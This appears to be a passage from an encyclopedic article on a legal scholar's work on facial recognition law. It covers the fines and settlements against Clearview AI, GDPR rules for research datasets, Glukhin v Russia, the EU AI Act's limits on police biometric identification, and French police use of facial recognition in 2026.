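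In March 2022, the United States signed the Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty on recognising foreign judgments. Even if ratified, the treaty would be little help, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy. The legislation in New York, where Jasserand is qualified, also excludes fines and penalties. These obstacles would remain after all appeals ended, so the problem is more serious than the interim status of the early decisions suggests.

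Later events support her pessimism. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022. France added 5.2 million euros in 2023 because the company had not complied. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024, a decision Clearview called unenforceable. Morrow and Dincer, in *Clearview AI Is Deploying a California Law Meant to Protect Activists*, observed that the European fines had not stopped Clearview from profiting from people's data.

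The UK regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, less than half the £17 million it had first proposed, according to Sophos' *Clearview AI image-scraping face recognition service hit with €20m fine in France*. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of the GDPR. In October 2025 a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues. The ruling supports Jasserand's view that the GDPR can apply to Clearview, but it does not make the fine easier to collect.

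Regulators have more power over Clearview's customers in their own countries. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about 250,000 euros in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully and without an impact assessment. The European Data Protection Board also doubted that any EU or national law allowed police to use the service. The privacy organisation NOYB has instead pursued the company's managers, filing a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 that could expose them to prosecution if they travel to Europe.

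American lawsuits have had more direct effects. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clearview agreed to stop licensing its database to most private companies and individuals and to let Illinois residents opt out, according to Moritz College of Law (2023). In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate class settlement that gives the people affected 23 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $50 million. Both settlements let Clearview keep selling to police forces.

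### Photographs for research datasets

Academic researchers also collect photographs of faces from the internet. They need very large numbers of them to train and test recognition software, and cannot realistically ask everyone shown for consent. The well-known MegaFace dataset consists of millions of photographs from Flickr. Jasserand (2022), in *Research, the GDPR, and Mega Biometric Training Datasets*, examined whether researchers in the EU could lawfully build such a dataset and concluded that it would be rather difficult.

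The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected, provided there are safeguards. Researchers need not inform each person if this would take disproportionate effort. They may also process sensitive data without consent, but only if EU or national legislation permits it, and the rules differ between member states.

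These concessions are most useful to an organisation that already holds the data, such as a hospital with patient records. Researchers who copy photographs from a website are collecting the data themselves, so they need their own legal ground, as Clearview did. A university with strict access controls has a better case than a company that sells searches, but the people in the pictures did not agree to either use.

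Jasserand had hoped that the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 would open up personal data for research, but she called it a missed opportunity. The Act promotes "data altruism", under which people volunteer their data for purposes of general interest. Because the scheme relies on consent for personal data, it cannot easily supply millions of face images. Jasserand warned that researchers might instead train their software outside the EU, on datasets that EU data protection law does not cover.

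## Necessity, the AI Act and independent research, 2024–2026

Jasserand returned to the University of Groningen in February 2024 as an assistant professor of law, again within the STeP group. She has since become an independent researcher under the name LawTech Research, with affiliations at KU Leuven and IViR. The date of the move is uncertain because IViR's profile does not give one, and the University of Groningen's staff page still listed her as an assistant professor on 1 October 2025.

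Her main work from this period is a book chapter, *Facial Recognition in Public Spaces and the Principle of Necessity*, in which Jasserand (2025) examines whether the EU had any proof that police need facial recognition in public places when it allowed some uses in the AI Act. Her thesis had mostly dealt with safeguards, such as a judge's approval or a duty to notify. The chapter addresses the more basic question of whether police have a good reason to use the technology at all, since safeguards matter only if they do.

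### Necessity and proportionality

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter allows limits on the rights to privacy and data protection under five conditions. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, pursue an objective of general interest or protect other people's rights, be necessary for that purpose, and be proportionate.

Courts often merge the last two conditions, necessity and proportionality in the narrow sense, although necessity depends largely on evidence and proportionality calls for a value judgement. Suppose a city wants to use live facial recognition to catch pickpockets at a railway station. The cameras are necessary only if nothing less intrusive would work equally well. If extra patrols would catch as many thieves, the cameras fail this test, however serious the thefts are. If patrols would catch fewer, the city must still show that the cameras are proportionate,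 meaning that the benefit of catching the thieves outweighs the harm of scanning every traveller's face.

The EU's Court of Justice requires that a limit on privacy or data protection be "strictly necessary", while the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, requires that it be "necessary in a democratic society". "Necessary" in the second test means more than useful or desirable but less than indispensable. The state must show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the interference proportionate. Governments have some discretion in judging the need, and more where European states disagree. The two standards are linked because the right to privacy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same meaning as the Convention's.

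Jasserand found that neither court reliably compares a measure with its alternatives. Both tend to check instead whether the legislation contains enough safeguards. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, an adviser to the Court of Justice suggested considering a "quick freeze", in which companies preserve particular data once the authorities ask for them, but the judges did not discuss it.

Her criticism fits some judgments better than others, because the Court of Justice has sometimes applied the fuller test she recommends. In *Tele2 Sverige*, it accepted that states could order targeted storage, a less intrusive alternative to keeping everyone's records. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), which Jasserand cites for the phrase "strict necessity", it annulled parts of the EU rules on publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients, partly because the EU institutions had not considered less intrusive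 ways to publish the information.

For a practical version of that test, Jasserand drew four questions from a 2017 toolkit by the European Data Protection Supervisor. What objective does facial recognition in public places serve? Why is that objective critical for the functioning of society? Is there scientific evidence that the technology is necessary and effective? If so, is it the least restrictive of the equally effective measures? The Supervisor considers safeguards only after these questions.

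### *Glukhin v Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on police facial recognition in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The case concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist being prosecuted over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him within two days, although the pictures did not include his name. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

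Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record or disclose it. The European Court of Human Rights (2023), in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, inferred that the police had used it, because nothing else explained how quickly they identified him and the government did not deny it. In its defence, the government had cited a decree on underground cameras that detect and identify "target persons".

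The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages. They held that facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live use requires the highest level of justification. Russian law allowed the technology for any offence, however minor. Glukhin had not harmed anyone or disrupted anything, so there was no pressing social need to use it against him, and such use could deter others from protesting.

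In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges expressly left open whether facial recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024) concluded that they considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. Jasserand found the outcome logical but of little help to legislators, because the court had weighed the circumstances of one case without defining which police uses could meet a pressing social need. She also questioned whether judges should settle the matter while European governments were divided over it.

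*The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) reports that the judgment did not change police practice in Moscow. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, but the judgment remains a precedent for the Council's member states.

### The AI Act's rules on police use

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning live police use of facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions, and the Council of the EU agreed. The Commission acknowledged that the technology could have a chilling effect on democracy. It still wanted to allow live use where strictly necessary for public security, and cited responses to a public consultation from France, Finland, Denmark and the Czech Republic. Its 2020 counter-terrorism plan had already mentioned "detecting terrorists on the move". Supporters of exceptions also pointed to the search for missing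 or abducted children.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live identification in public places by anyone, including companies. It would have let the police search recorded images only to prosecute specific serious crimes, and only with a judge's authorisation. The Parliament argued that live identification affects a large part of the population, deters people from assembling and gives whoever operates it uncontrollable power. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a complete ban in 2021.

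Critics came from both sides. Gikay, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, argued against a complete ban on police use of live facial recognition. Jakubowska (2023), in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, warned that some legislators might claim to defend human rights in the AI Act while undermining them.

Jasserand entered this debate in 2023 with *The Future AI Act and Facial Recognition Technologies in Public Spaces*, an article subtitled "nice to have or strictly necessary", which applied both courts' tests to the Commission's proposal. The later chapter extends the analysis to the final Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 (the chapter gives the year as 2024). The Commission and the Council largely prevailed on police use of live facial recognition.

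Article 5(1)(h) of the Act bans live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Member states may pass legislation that permits it in three situations:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
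- the search for a suspect in a serious crime that the Act lists and that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

In a June 2025 lecture, Jasserand gave examples of what the exceptions allow and exclude. After a terrorist attack, the police could use live cameras to look for a suspect near a railway station. They could not use them to look for a child whom a relative might abduct, because the first exception covers only actual victims.

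The police must obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which has to find the use necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone. Contributors to Verfassungsblog, an academic site on constitutional law, considered these safeguards insufficient and the exceptions vague.

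Article 26(10) covers police searches of recorded images, such as security footage of a robbery. The Act classes systems for such searches as high-risk but does not ban them. A search must have a link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. The police need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the offence. This exception could cover many searches, because police often search recordings to identify an unknown person. The Parliament had wanted to limit searches to serious crimes, but Article 26(10) does not.

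### Jasserand's assessment of the rules

Jasserand accepted that the three exceptions to the ban on live use serve legitimate aims. According to Recital 33 in the Act's preamble, live use in these situations is strictly necessary and the public interest in it outweighs the risks. She looked for evidence to support this and found none. Neither the Commission's impact assessment nor the proposal nor the final Act discusses a less intrusive alternative. She concluded that the exceptions were primarily a political decision, and that the legislators had added safeguards instead of demonstrating a need.

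She found even less justification for the rules on recorded images, since the Act does not explain why a later search is less risky than a live one. Several member states, including France, already allowed such searches and had an interest in keeping them. In 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that facial recognition was "absolutely necessary" for criminal investigations because the police could not compare so many photographs by hand. Jasserand considered this far from the European Data Protection Supervisor's standard. The ruling shows that the software saves labour, but not that investigators lack other ways to find a suspect.

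The ban also leaves out private operators such as supermarkets, which must follow the GDPR and, once they apply, the Act's high-risk rules. Jasserand pointed out that the systems work and can discriminate in the same way whoever uses them, yet the Act does not explain why only police use falls under the ban.

Her argument shows that the legislators did not justify the exceptions, but it leaves open whether someone else could. The Act restricts what member states may permit and does not itself empower the police to scan anybody, so national parliaments could still supply the missing evidence when they legislate, as Jasserand acknowledged. The Act also requires a national authority to assess the necessity of each live use. But an official approving one urgent search is poorly placed to decide whether the police need the technology at all, and may treat recital 33 as settling the question.

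Tracol found no clear, quantifiable proof of the benefits of facial recognition in policing. He reports that Austrian police had searched recorded images 581 times and identified 83 suspects, one for every seven searches. This suggests that the software sometimes works, but to establish necessity, the police would also have to show how many of the 83 they could not have found by less intrusive means.

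### The delayed timetable and the new rules on deepfakes

The ban on live police use has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for violating the Act's bans since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 26(10), were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in law enforcement to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Until then, only the Law Enforcement Directive and national legislation restrict most police searches of recorded images.

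The same amendment added two bans in an area Jasserand had already studied. In *Deceptive Deepfakes*, a paper for a biometrics conference in Darmstadt, Jasserand (2024) compared how American and EU law deal with realistic AI-generated content that harms people or spreads disinformation. She found no single approach. Victims could use older laws on privacy, intellectual property and image rights, while newer laws dealt with particular problems such as election manipulation or pornography made without consent. She argued that the law should cover everyone involved, from creators to distributors and, for child pornography, possibly viewers, and that victims needed a way to defend their "digital self".

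Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains both bans in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Providers also had until that date to introduce technical means of marking AI-generated content, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The bans apply to those who supply or use such systems. Websites that distribute the images fall under other laws, so the amendment covers only part of what Jasserand proposed.

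### Police searches in practice

Jasserand's 2025 lecture applied the rules to several police cases. One was the trial of Dominique Pelicot, a Frenchman who had drugged his wife and filmed other men raping her. Police used facial recognition to identify men in the videos. Jasserand asked which software they had used, whether they had compared the images with the national police database, and on what legal basis. She noted that no legal basis existed for taking comparison pictures from social media. There are strong grounds for searching recordings when the crime is this serious and the suspects are on film, but the police still need a legal basis.

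Another case concerned a Hungarian law of March 2025 under which people could be fined for attending banned events such as Pride marches, and cameras could be used to identify them. Jasserand asked whether this fell under the AI Act's ban, since it was unclear if the identification would be live or retrospective. Whether the offence is classified as criminal also matters, because the Act defines law enforcement mainly by reference to criminal offences. Hungary would find it harder to avoid the Convention, because *Glukhin* also involved a peaceful protester and a minor offence.

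The lecture also covered the TAJ, a French police database of suspects, victims and missing people that held about six million facial images in 2019. French police can compare a face from a recording with these images. Tracol counted 16 EU member states, including France, whose police search recorded images this way.

In October 2026, protests that had begun in French secondary schools grew into a wider movement against the cost of living. After violence on 17 October, police took 2,700 people into custody and 217 went to prison, according to Euronews' *Violences du 17 octobre en France* (2026). The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify participants, as reported in *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that wants to ban the technology outright. The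 group had brought the case that the Council of State decided in 2022.

The police have plenty of footage to search, from street cameras, shops, drones and the protesters' own posts. In *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), La Quadrature du Net points out that the TAJ can include people who were never prosecuted. Citing the investigative outlet Disclose, the group says there were up to one million facial recognition searches in 2024.

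Officers also use facial recognition in the street. La Brèche's *Les forces de l'ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), an interview with the Disclose journalist Ariane Lavrilleux, describes a tool on the work phones of all French police officers and gendarmes. An 18-year-old in Marseille told Disclose that officers had photographed him in April 2025 and learned his immigration status without asking for his papers. It is debatable whether the AI Act's ban covers such a check. The result is almost immediate, as in live identification. But the Act defines remote identification as working without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance, and here the officer stands in front of one person.

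Searching footage of the October protests after the event is not live use, so the ban does not apply, and Article 26(10) will not take effect until December 2027. France must still comply with the Directive's strict-necessity test and with the Convention. Under *Glukhin*, police looking for someone filmed attacking a passer-by have a much stronger justification than police trying to identify everyone at a march. The Council of State's 2022 reasoning does not distinguish between the two, because the database contains the same number of photographs in both cases.
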